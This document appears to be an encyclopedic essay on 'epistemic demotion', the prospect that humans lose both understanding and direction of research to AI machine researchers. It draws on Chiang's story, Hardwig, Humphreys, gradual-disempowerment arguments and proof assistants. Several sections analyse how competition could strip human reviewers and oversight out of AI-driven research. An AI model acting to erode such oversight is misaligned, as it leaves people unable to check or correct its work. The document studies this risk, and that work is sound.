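# Epistemic demotion: how humans could lose the understanding and the direction of research

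## What it would mean for humans to be demoted in the search for knowledge

Epistemic demotion is a possible change in which humans stop carrying out and directing collective inquiry, and instead receive results that they neither understand nor chose to seek. Collective inquiry covers all organised knowledge, from mathematics and biology to history. Machine researchers, meaning AI systems or teams of them that do research with little human help, are the most likely to replace people in this role. Knowledge could keep growing during this change, and faster than before.

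The idea predates today's AI systems. In June 2000 the journal *Nature* published "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no report of original research for 25 years. The leading research is done by "metahumans", people whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth. They share findings by digital neural transfer, a direct link that ordinary brains cannot use, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. The human scientists who have stayed in the profession practise "hermeneutics", or interpretation. Some decipher the translated papers. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them, rather than to make rival products. The most speculative branch observes metahuman laboratories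 from a distance with a neutrino detector, itself a metahuman device that no human can explain.

Critics within the story call all this a waste of time, like Native Americans researching bronze smelting when European steel tools are readily available. The editor replies that humans are not competing with metahumans, and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. The editor's stronger argument is that metahumans, despite their advantages, tend to be unaware of human concerns. The existing gene therapy works only on embryos. Another therapy might let adults gradually raise their minds to the metahuman level, but exploring it "might not even occur to metahumans". The editor thinks that possibility alone justifies continuing human research.

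This argument concerns which questions get asked, and it holds only while the superior minds do not know what humans want. If they did know, or if humans could send them a request, humans would need other reasons to do the research themselves. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, discuss the story under its later title, "The Evolution of Human Science", and find in it a concern with power, specifically with who constructs knowledge, when and why. That concern is distinct from the human readers' trouble in following the papers.

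### Two losses and four combinations

Epistemic demotion is humanity's loss of the ability to understand collective inquiry, to share in directing it, or both. Understanding means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and notice errors. Direction means choosing which questions researchers pursue and in what order. Because the definition concerns ability, a university department that lets a machine pick its next ten problems, but could take the choice back tomorrow, has delegated direction without losing it.

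Since people could lose either ability without the other, there are four possible positions.

| | Humans direct inquiry | Humans do not direct inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans understand the results** | Ordinary science. Example: physicists decide to measure how often high-energy light produces charmed particles, and between them can explain the answer. | A curriculum set by others. Example: Chiang's scientists decipher metahuman papers on the genetics of tissue matching, a subject no human chose. |
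| **Humans do not understand the results** | Asking questions of an oracle. Example: a biologist asks an AI system for the shape of a protein and receives an accurate answer with no account of why the protein folds that way. | Full demotion. Example: Chiang's metahumans build a giant collider under the Gobi Desert, and humans can only argue about the neutrinos it emits. |

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that returns a correct answer to any question, whether a vaccine or a machine-checkable proof, without explanation of why it is correct. Someone still has to decide what to ask. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, is the closest thing to such an oracle in daily use. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), it does not reveal the principles behind its successful predictions. The likeness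 is imperfect because biologists can still check a prediction by determining the structure in the laboratory.

The curriculum is the less familiar case, in which people understand a subject without directing it, as a pupil can learn algebra very well with no say in the syllabus. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect that AI agents may come to work as "educators", who design what people learn, and as "archivists", who reorganise stores of knowledge and so influence what stays accessible. People taught by good machine educators might understand a great deal but have chosen little of it. Direction here means direction over the work that produces new knowledge. Chiang's interpreters choose which texts to decipher, so they direct their own studies, but they have no say in the research that produces the texts.

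Actual research will seldom fit into just one cell. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's "hybrid scenario", in which humans and machines coexist and people translate the relevant parts of a machine's procedure into their own terms. Humans who lose understanding may also soon lose control over the direction of research, since someone who understands nothing of a field has a poor basis for choosing its next question.

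"Epistemic demotion" is not a settled term, and most existing terms cover only one side of it. Several concern understanding. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists could produce more while understanding less. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, uses "intellectual dependency" for people needing AI to explain AI-generated theories. Marchal and colleagues raise the narrower risk of "cognitive deskilling", which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that used to build it.

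Other phrases are more about direction. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a risk that academics "cede epistemic agency" and end up overseeing outputs they did little to shape. The essay *Epistemic erosion* links the decline of human thinking to "gradual disempowerment", a broader term for humanity's slow loss of influence over its own institutions. "Epistemic disruption", which *Beware epistemic collapse* credits to MacAskill and Moorhouse, refers to the upheaval in people's relation to knowledge that very rapid AI progress would bring. Heidari and Mohseni come closest to the two-part definition. They would let researchers delegate a task to AI only where humans keep both understanding and direction, but they have no single word for losing them.

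### Understanding, and what a checked proof leaves out

A traveller can know that the next train leaves at 4:15 just by hearing it from a reliable source. Understanding requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand how engines work, and so can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Philosophers dispute whether this takes a special mental ability or only more knowledge of the ordinary kind, but on either account the mechanics can do things that someone who has only memorised a list of facts about engines cannot.

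Understanding is therefore harder to pass on. A teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works cannot be sure that the class will understand it. Some philosophers conclude that testimony cannot pass on understanding at all, while others point to easy cases. If a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once why she is late, because he already has the concepts he needs. This second view seems better. On this view, whether people could learn from a machine researcher would depend on how far its results are from the concepts they already have. A result's legibility is the extent to which it is expressed in concepts, and at a length, that humans can follow and use.

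A feeling of understanding is poor evidence of actual understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gains lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

The gap between knowing and understanding is clearest in mathematics, where people can be nearly certain of a result without understanding it at all. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier statements under a fixed rule. No step relies on intuition, so a program can check the proof. People write and check such proofs with software called proof assistants. Lean, which first appeared in 2013, is widely used. If the checker works, a successful check shows that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. People must still make sure that the statement means what they intended.

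A proof can be checked without being understood. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The claim holds for *n* = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)², which proves it for every *n*. A student or a program can confirm every step of that algebra without understanding why the sums are squares. A drawing shows the reason. If *n*² dots are arranged in a square, a border along two adjacent sides needs *n* dots on each side and one at the corner, 2*n* + 1 in all, and adding it makes the next square. This picture is easy to find, but a formal proof of many thousands of lines may have none that anyone can see. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them with Lean proofs. Heidari and Mohseni class such results as "verified" but not "understood" until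 people can explain, defend and contest them.

### Ordinary dependence and its limit

People depend on one another for nearly everything they believe, and this dependence is not in itself a demotion. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that it can be rational. Suppose that person A has evidence for a proposition *p*, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. B may be unable to gather the evidence, judge it or even follow it. Hardwig argues that B's belief in *p* is still rational, since otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

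This is epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief on the word of others who have the reasons for it, without having those reasons oneself. Hardwig adds that B usually ought to defer, which means adopting another's judgement because it is more reliable. B can raise objections, but only people with A's training can tell whether they are good. How far this duty extends to machines is unsettled. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favours treating an AI system's verdict as one part of a person's evidence, partly because this keeps users engaged and slows the decay of their expertise.

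B's reasons show that A knows what he is talking about, but they add nothing to the case for *p* itself. B may rely on C, who relies on A, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence for *p*. Otherwise each person only vouches for the next, and nobody has established *p*.

Like laypeople, scientists rely on other people's expertise for most of what they use. Hardwig's main example is the charmed-particle measurement in the table above, which *Physical Review Letters* published under 99 names. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Most theorists could not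 have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Hardwig offers two ways to describe such a case and leaves the choice to the reader. Either individuals can know things at second hand, perhaps without fully understanding them, or the community knows the result and no single member does. On both descriptions, no scientist holds all the reasons for the result, but each reason is held by someone whom others can question. Humans begin to be demoted in understanding when there are some reasons that no human holds.

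Boge and Paul Grünke draw the same boundary with a three-level scale. A process is opaque when people do not know all the elements that bear on its outcome, essentially opaque when a given person cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque when no one can. Particle physics is essentially opaque to most of the people who believe its results, but only fundamental opacity is a loss to everybody.

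Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that science has already crossed a line of this sort. On the accepted view, scientists may rely on an instrument they cannot follow as long as somebody trustworthy understands how it works and answers for it. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for many AI applications, because they compute too fast and in too complex a way. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 to argue that nobody needs to understand the inner workings as long as trustworthy researchers have tested the system's reliability for the purpose in hand. This reply helps justify believing the prediction, but people still lack an explanation of it, and Heidari and Mohseni answer the reply on that ground.

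Two cautions apply to this use of Hardwig's chain. First, demotion depends on whether humans can understand the result, not the process that produced it. A machine may find a proof by means nobody can trace, and a graduate student may then follow the proof in an afternoon. Second, a thousand people could each check a thousand lines of a million-line formal proof. A human would then have checked every step, but still nobody could say why the theorem was true. A community can share out understanding, but as Heidari and Mohseni note, drawing on the philosopher Boyd, group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything.

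### Who "we" are

Warnings that "we" will no longer understand science, or no longer steer it, run together three groups whose situations differ.

The first is the public, most of whom have never been able to follow the research frontier. A reader with some university physics commented on *Science as Hermeneutics*, a theoretical physicist's blog post about Chiang's story, that he already watches and interprets the work of professionals much as the story's humans watch the metahumans. He told the physicist, "The metahumans have arrived and you are one of them." The public also has little say in the direction of research. Heidari and Mohseni grant that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected.

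Experts are the second group, and they have more to lose. The same physicist finds the story's hermeneutics familiar from ordinary work on particle collisions, where physicists calculate by an old, slow method, study the resulting formulas, and look for patterns that hint at a principle. The resemblance is only partial, because physicists devised the old method, understand it, and chose the problem. If the specialists in a field could no longer explain its new results to one another, the public might notice no difference at first. It would still hear that experts had established a result, even though no expert knew the reasons for it.

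The definition of epistemic demotion refers to humanity as a whole, which makes it a stricter standard. If a few dozen employees of one company understood what its machines had found and decided what the machines looked for next, nearly everyone else, including experts, would have lost their place in research, but humanity would not have been demoted. Jeannot worries about political and industrial actors capturing the scientific agenda. That would transfer the direction of research from some humans to others. It may be a grave injustice, but other humans can contest and reverse it by familiar political means.

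### Knowing less than machines, and knowing less than before

Demotion can be relative or absolute. In relative demotion, machines know more than people do, while human knowledge holds steady or grows. In absolute demotion, people know less than they did before. In chess, for example, Jeannot points out that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine ranks one move above another, and that players trust the move because the engine wins. This does not reduce what grandmasters know about chess, so the demotion is relative.

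Suppose that a field has 1,000 established results and its specialists understand 900 of them. Machine researchers then add 99,000 more, and the specialists come to understand 2,000 in all. The share they understand has dropped from 90 per cent to 2 per cent, even though they understand more than twice as many results as before. This is relative demotion, and Chiang's scientists are in the same position, since their interpretations still add to human knowledge. If the specialists had instead let their training lapse until they understood only 600 results, the demotion would be absolute as well.

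Humans could likewise lose the direction of research in two ways. They might keep choosing the questions for their own laboratories while machines directed a growing share of all research elsewhere, or they might lose the choices they now make.

Relative demotion only requires machines to produce results faster than people can absorb them. Absolute demotion requires a further mechanism. Jeannot argues that if an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions have a reason to hire fewer students. There would then be fewer trained scientists and less capacity to evaluate and correct the machines. Heidari and Mohseni argue that the volume of publication puts researchers out of touch with their own field, so shared understanding shrinks as the written record grows. Both arguments are based on incentives and attention rather than measurements of an actual decline.

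If the machines failed or their owners withdrew them after a purely relative demotion, researchers could resume work from the point human understanding had reached, with many unexplained results to study. After an absolute demotion, they would first have to recover what earlier generations had known, perhaps from books that nobody living had learned to understand.

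## The view that humans will lose both understanding and direction

On the most pessimistic view of machine research, people will end up like the scientists in Chiang's story, interpreting work they did not choose and mostly cannot follow. Several authors have supplied parts of the argument for this view, though few would accept all of it. The strongest form of the argument has five premises.

| | Premise | Question that tests it |
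|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine researchers will outdo humans at producing results. | Who chooses the questions? |
| 2 | Many of these results will exceed what humans can follow in the time available. | Can people understand what machine researchers find? |
| 3 | Keeping humans in the loop costs speed, so competition will remove them. | Who chooses the questions? |
| 4 | People who stop doing research will lose the ability to do it. | Does reliance on machines wear away the ability to understand? |
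| 5 | People who cannot judge research cannot direct it. | Can people direct research they do not understand? |

The first premise depends partly on who chooses the problems, because a good result needs a good problem, and a machine could be better than people at solving problems but worse at choosing them. Who chooses also matters for the third premise, since people who still choose the problems are still in the loop. The argument needs the fourth premise because people who hand research over but could still take it back have not been demoted.

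OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are strong evidence for the first premise in one field. The other premises need more argument.

### From hybrid to automated science

Paul Humphreys worked out much of the vocabulary for this prospect in the 2000s, when scientists used computers mainly for calculation and simulation. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he compared computers with scientific instruments, because a computer extends the mathematics people can do much as a telescope extends what they can see. He concluded that human abilities are no longer the final standard of what counts as knowledge. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) quotes his claim that "in extending ourselves, scientific epistemology is no longer human epistemology". Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, which philosophers had nearly always treated as a theory of what humans can know.

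Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which machines carry out at least part of science and humans deal with the results, from an automated scenario, in which machines carry out all of it. A hybrid science has to express its results in a form that suits both the computer and its human users, so a weather model that produces millions of numbers also has to produce a map, which an automated science would not need. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but he expected the hybrid one in the near term and confined his paper to it. The essay *More-than-human science* places current research at an advanced hybrid stage, in which humans still decide what to study.

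Even the hybrid scenario creates what Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament", the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. It arises because most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

The words "in practice" matter because the philosopher Manfred Stöckler had objected that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without a computer. Humphreys dismisses this as a fantasy, because a prediction has to arrive before the event. A weather forecast is useless if it takes longer to calculate than the weather takes to arrive. The second premise also needs the qualification "in practice", because a reader with unlimited time might be able to follow every result that machines produce, but that would not help a scientist with a 40-year career.

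Humphreys also gives an example in which the result, and not only the process, is hard to understand. The physicist Steven Weinberg imagined a computer that could track every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of data, and people could find turbulence or temperature in it only if they already had those concepts. Some simulations produce patterns that no existing concept fits, so scientists have to invent new descriptions for them, a task that machines would take over in an automated science.

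Humphreys was not pessimistic about this. His essay *Thinking Outside the Brain* uses "anthropocentric predicament" in an older sense, for the worry that people can know the world only from a human perspective, which evolution has partly fixed. He expects scientific advances to make much of that worry irrelevant. The two predicaments are connected because the methods that free knowledge from human limits also produce the results that humans struggle to evaluate. In a review of *Extending Ourselves*, Thagard adds that the book probably gives too little weight to explanation compared with prediction. He points out that researchers in psychology and neuroscience build computer models mainly to show how a proposed mechanism could produce what they observe, and such models increase human understanding.

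Even if machines literally extend people's minds, people could still lose understanding as the machines improve. Toon discusses the extended mind thesis, which holds that a device outside the head can be part of someone's thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head. On this account, a microscope can become part of a biologist's eyesight. But if a correct proof simply appeared in a mathematician's mind, with no sense of why it worked, she would have gained a theorem without understanding it, even though the process took place inside her head.

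### Why results might outrun human understanding

The computational biologist Matthew Carter gives the fullest defence of the second premise in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). He warns that the scientific knowledge AI systems produce could become incompatible with human understanding. His concern is with the systems' output, whether or not anyone understands how they work internally.

Part of Carter's argument is that AI systems have no built-in reason to keep to the categories human scientists use. He follows Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who held that science alternates between long quiet periods and revolutions in its basic ideas. Scientists took generations to absorb germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics. Carter thinks AI could bring about such a change in years or months, and that people may have to accept science that is somewhat harder to understand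 if they want machines to make real breakthroughs.

The history supports only part of this. Quantum mechanics was strange to the physicists of the 1920s, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. Kuhn's revolutions are evidence that people need time to learn new concepts, but not that some concepts are beyond them.

Carter expects the gap to widen once machine researchers form their own communities. In January 2026 users registered more than 2.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network reserved for AI agents, and some of the agents stopped using English. Carter concedes that Moltbook is much closer to low-quality machine chatter than to science. It is also weak evidence because a message in an invented code may still express an ordinary idea. Machine research communities could still plausibly widen the gap. Human specialists already develop jargon that outsiders cannot read,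 and a research community with no human readers would have little reason to limit its jargon.

Carter's chief fear is that discoveries will go unused. A discovery helps nobody until it has passed through laboratories, hospitals and regulators, which may be unable to read or act on so much output. He mentions "Démodé", a short story by Steven Peck in which AI systems produce eight million research papers a day. If the world's roughly ten million working researchers all gave up research and each read one paper a day, they could just keep up, but most papers would have a single reader, and nobody would have time to connect one paper with another.

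Carter also says that people cannot use discoveries they cannot interpret. His own example, the diabetes drug metformin, fits this claim badly, because millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years and researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Carter replies that the drug came from a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials. But a clinical trial can show that a drug is safe and effective whatever its origin. Institutions are therefore more likely to leave a discovery unused because they have too many to test than because it is hard to understand. If doctors prescribed a drug that no human could explain, patients would benefit, but the loss of understanding would remain.

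The argument about volume becomes stronger if research speeds up. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year. They think AI's total research effort will probably match the human total within two decades, after which overall effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

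They calculate that getting a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, or roughly double every year. This figure allows for two kinds of diminishing returns: problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows about five-fold a year, or ten million-fold over the decade. The calculation assumes that AI can do the work of human researchers and that computing power and software keep improving, but it leaves a wide margin for error.

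People would not speed up to match faster technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. They also imagine a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everybody is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. Scientific training would also fall behind, since a physicist who began a five-year doctorate at the start of the compressed decade would graduate when physics had already reached its 1975 state.

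MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly about decisions, such as how to control new weapons, and say less about whether scientists could understand the science. They think AI's effect on human reasoning will probably be positive overall, because AI systems could check facts, make forecasts and give good advice. Their argument supports the claim that people will be short of time, but they do not conclude that people will lose their understanding of science.

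*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a revised version of the essay *Beware epistemic collapse*, disputes their optimism. It uses "epistemic collapse" to mean a systemic breakdown of how humanity decides what is true. It argues that fact-checking works only while people agree on what counts as evidence, and that rapid discoveries might upset that agreement. People would not have the years an AI forecaster needs to earn trust through its record. Those who refused mind-enhancing technology would be like children in a world run by adults they could not understand.

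The author has since retreated from some of this, and in the revised essay calls much of the language "overly dramatic" and gives only 30 per cent confidence to the specific claims. The author still puts the chance of some epistemic collapse during an intelligence explosion at 70 per cent. According to a more hopeful note from March 2026, society could probably avoid a collapse if it managed to build the tools for collective reasoning that Forethought has described.

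A reader's objection, printed with the essay, is that people are freest to hold wild beliefs where mistakes do not affect them, as with the age of the Earth. They are much more reliable about which side of the road to drive on, so most people would have a reason to keep listening to a forecaster that was always right. This seems sound for practical matters, but it does not cover discoveries that affect nobody's daily life, which include most of pure science. In any case, epistemic demotion could happen even while the public agreed about what was true, if people trusted the machines but no human understood why the machines were right.

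### Chess teams and the limits of the comparison

Chess is the standard precedent for the claim that people will drop out of research once machines are good enough. In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won the first game of a match against Deep Blue, an IBM computer, but narrowly lost the match, 3½ to 2½. For some years afterwards, teams of humans and computers, which players called "centaurs", played better than either did alone. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers.

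Carter argues that AI for science is now approaching its own centaur phase, and that the phase will be short. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess from scratch in under four hours and then decisively beat its rivals. Carter says that after that "a human partner added nothing", but he cites no matches between centaurs and engines playing alone. He does cite the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton found that, across AI research, systems that make full use of computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around human knowledge. The World Computer Chess Championship was played for the last time in October 2024, because its organisers saw no research value in making unbeatable programs stronger.

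Science differs from chess in several ways, and only some of them make science harder to follow. One of these is that chess has fixed rules. Carter notes that a stronger engine cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a stronger scientific intelligence could change the concepts people use to describe the world. A grandmaster who cannot explain an engine's move still knows what the move was and what counts as winning.

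In chess, a thousand games between an engine and a centaur (a human and an engine playing as a team) would settle whether the human helps. Research has no test that is as quick and undisputed. It may take decades to establish a theory's worth, and a laboratory that dismissed its scientists could not easily tell whether its work had improved. This uncertainty could protect people's jobs, or it could lead managers to dismiss people who were still catching important errors.

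Many sciences need experiments, which take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in drug development and high-energy physics than in mathematics or computer science, because nobody can hurry a human drug trial or do particle physics without a collider. They give three reasons why research would still accelerate overall. Rapid progress in some fields could make up for slow progress in others. AI systems could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They would also have advantages that no human has, such as much faster thinking and expertise in many fields at once. These are good reasons to expect more progress in total, but people would still have more time to understand each result in the slower fields.

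Experiments also cost money and need permission, whereas a chess engine can run on a laptop without either. A new collider needs government funding, and a drug trial needs consenting patients and a regulator's approval. As long as humans control funding and permission, they have some say in what machines investigate, even if they contribute nothing to the investigation.

Mathematics resembles chess more closely than any laboratory science does. It doesn't require patients or colliders, and a proof assistant can check a formal proof without human help. If the chess pattern repeats anywhere, it should repeat there first. But the precedent is limited even in mathematics, because humans set AlphaZero's only objective, which was to win. The history of centaurs supports the claim that people may add nothing to solving a problem, but not the claim that they will stop deciding which problems to solve.

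### How competition could remove people

The argument for that further claim comes mainly from work on society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They point out that people influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also implicitly, because the institutions need human workers and human thought to function. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

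Once machines can do the work better and more cheaply, humans lose the implicit influence they had by doing it. Companies that insist on close human supervision fall behind companies that let AI systems decide, and may go out of business. Supervision may not achieve much anyway, because AI work will probably be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. The pressure is hard to resist because a human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. This can happen even if nobody wants it and the AI systems don't misbehave.

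Kulveit and colleagues name research as a field where similar arguments could apply, but they do not work out the case. The argument would be that human interests now affect the direction of science even without anyone planning it, because research requires human researchers. They drift towards problems they find interesting, talk one another out of bad ideas and sometimes refuse to work on weapons. If machines did the research, the only human influence left would be the deliberate choices of those who instructed the machines and funded the work.

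Competition would reinforce the change if human involvement slowed research. Suppose two laboratories use the same machine researchers, which take one day to complete a study, and each study builds on the one before. In the first laboratory, people spend six days reviewing each study before the next one starts. In the second, nobody reviews anything. After a year, the first has finished 52 studies and the second 365.

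Whether the second laboratory is really ahead depends on how often the machines make mistakes. If one study in a hundred contains a serious error that the machines miss, the second laboratory has only about a 1 in 40 chance of finishing the year without one, and every study after the error may be worthless. Competition therefore favours the centaur over a laboratory without reviewers, unless machines can catch nearly all their own errors or an error does little harm. A proof assistant removes much of the risk in mathematics, so the third premise is strongest there. It is weaker in medicine, where an error can kill people and a regulator can keep an unsupervised product off the market.

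*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters in research because if AI systems stopped improving while people could still catch their errors, a laboratory would gain by keeping its human reviewers.

Institutions can also change the terms of competition. Public bodies and charities pay for a great deal of science, and they could require grant-holders to explain their results to human specialists. A mathematics department does not go bankrupt when a company proves theorems faster. But governments compete with one another, and one that expected military or economic gains from faster research might drop this requirement. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that pressures in one area spread to others, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the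 money to influence the state.

People might begin to lose the ability to do research before machines fully replace them. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A student who thinks that AI will soon do all of chemistry has less reason to spend ten years becoming a chemist. If many students reason this way, there will be fewer chemists and employers will turn to machines sooner, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. This is the best support for the fourth premise, although Kulveit and colleagues present it as an argument about economic incentives and don't measure it among scientists.

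The loss might be hard to notice while it was happening. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. The same could happen in research. Newspapers would report more discoveries every year, and the period would look like a golden age of science, while human researchers made fewer and fewer of the choices that led to those discoveries.

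People might keep the formal power to choose research projects while machines make most of the decision by drawing up the list of options. For example, a health ministry might ask its machine researchers for proposals and receive 500, each with a one-paragraph summary that a minister can read. The minister could rank the summaries, but if nobody at the ministry understood the science, nobody could tell whether a summary was fair or whether the machines had left out a better project.

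The fifth premise goes too far, however, if it means that people without expertise cannot direct research at all. Patients who know no pharmacology can say which disease they want researchers to cure, and they can usually tell whether a treatment has helped them. If people lost their expertise, the questions they could no longer ask would be those that arise only within a science. For example, nobody without knowledge of particle physics would have thought to ask how often high-energy light produces charmed particles.

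## The view that results nobody understands do not complete the work of inquiry

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that machine researchers will outdo humans at producing results. In 2026, many mathematicians revived an older view that the purpose of research is human understanding rather than results. On this view, a machine that gives a correct answer without an explanation has left the main part of the work undone.

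### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

The usual source for this view is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the American geometer William Thurston. He wrote it in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned against speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, people who quote Thurston often forget that he was defending himself. Jaffe and Quinn worried about insight that lacked a complete proof, which is nearly the reverse of the situation in 2026, when mathematicians have complete proofs that they lack insight into.

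Thurston argues that mathematicians produce better ways for people to think. He rejects the picture in which they take some axioms, state a question formally and look for a chain of deductions that answers it, because that picture does not explain where the questions come from and is wrong about what people want from an answer. His example is people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they never really wanted the list.

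The derivative, a basic idea in calculus, shows what Thurston means. A student can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as a set of rules for manipulating symbols, or as the straight line that best fits a curve near a point. Thurston lists several more and says that the list never ends. The differences between these ways of thinking fade when someone translates them into formal definitions. The same loss happens when mathematicians write up their work. One specialist can often explain the idea of a new proof to another in minutes. A talk to the same specialists takes an hour, the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages that they need hours or days to read, and a formal proof is much longer still.

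In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted this as a proof had changed what they meant by "proof", because nobody could check the whole argument themselves. William Thurston thought that people wanted a proof they could understand, and that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem.

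Later events mostly support him. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) lists the four-colour theorem among those that have been formally proved, which leaves almost no room for doubt. Yet according to *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026), mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough, which they would not be doing if doubt had been the only problem.

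Doubt did matter in other cases. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, relied so heavily on computation that the referees could not fully certify it, and a large team then produced a formal proof. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Mathematicians evidently want more than one thing from a proof, and Thurston's claim is best read as being about which matters most.

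Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a graduate student he began working on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a closed book, and he soon proved a series of dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped entering it, although many interesting and approachable questions remained. Thurston attributes this partly to his papers, which assumed so much background that newcomers could not follow the key proofs. He also attributes it to his mistaken belief that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

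Machine researchers might affect a field in a similar way, except that Thurston understood his theorems. His account is one man's memory of one field, and the shortage of credit may have driven people away more than the shortage of understanding did. Jaffe and Quinn, in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, added that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about inferring what others need from his own experience.

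Part of Thurston's case for understanding is out of date. He believed that formal proofs were out of reach for the time being and that mathematics was reliable because people thought critically about ideas. At the time, mathematicians needed understanding to catch mistakes. Proof assistants can now do most of that checking, so the case for understanding has to rest on its other benefits.

### Why De Toffoli and Duede call a correct proof empty

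In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he had made with the company's AI model Claude, consisted of millions of lines of Lean code. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came with no paper explaining it. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede responded with *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

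They argue that, for most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true. Those ideas grew out of existing mathematics, and other mathematicians could learn them, discuss them and use them elsewhere. Such a proof also gives readers a reason for belief that does not depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians trust one another all the time, but anyone who doubts a theorem can in principle check the proof themselves, so in Hardwig's terms B, who relies on A's word, can always become A, who has the evidence.

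Ordinary proofs manage this despite gaps, unstated assumptions and frequent small mistakes. The standard explanation is that mathematicians could in principle convert a good ordinary proof into a formal one. On this view, the formal proof is the ideal and a journal proof approximates it. De Toffoli and Duede think that the large number of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink that ideal, because a program can check a formal proof that no person can follow. They propose defining a proof as something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, the Lean code is not a proof, even if it is correct.

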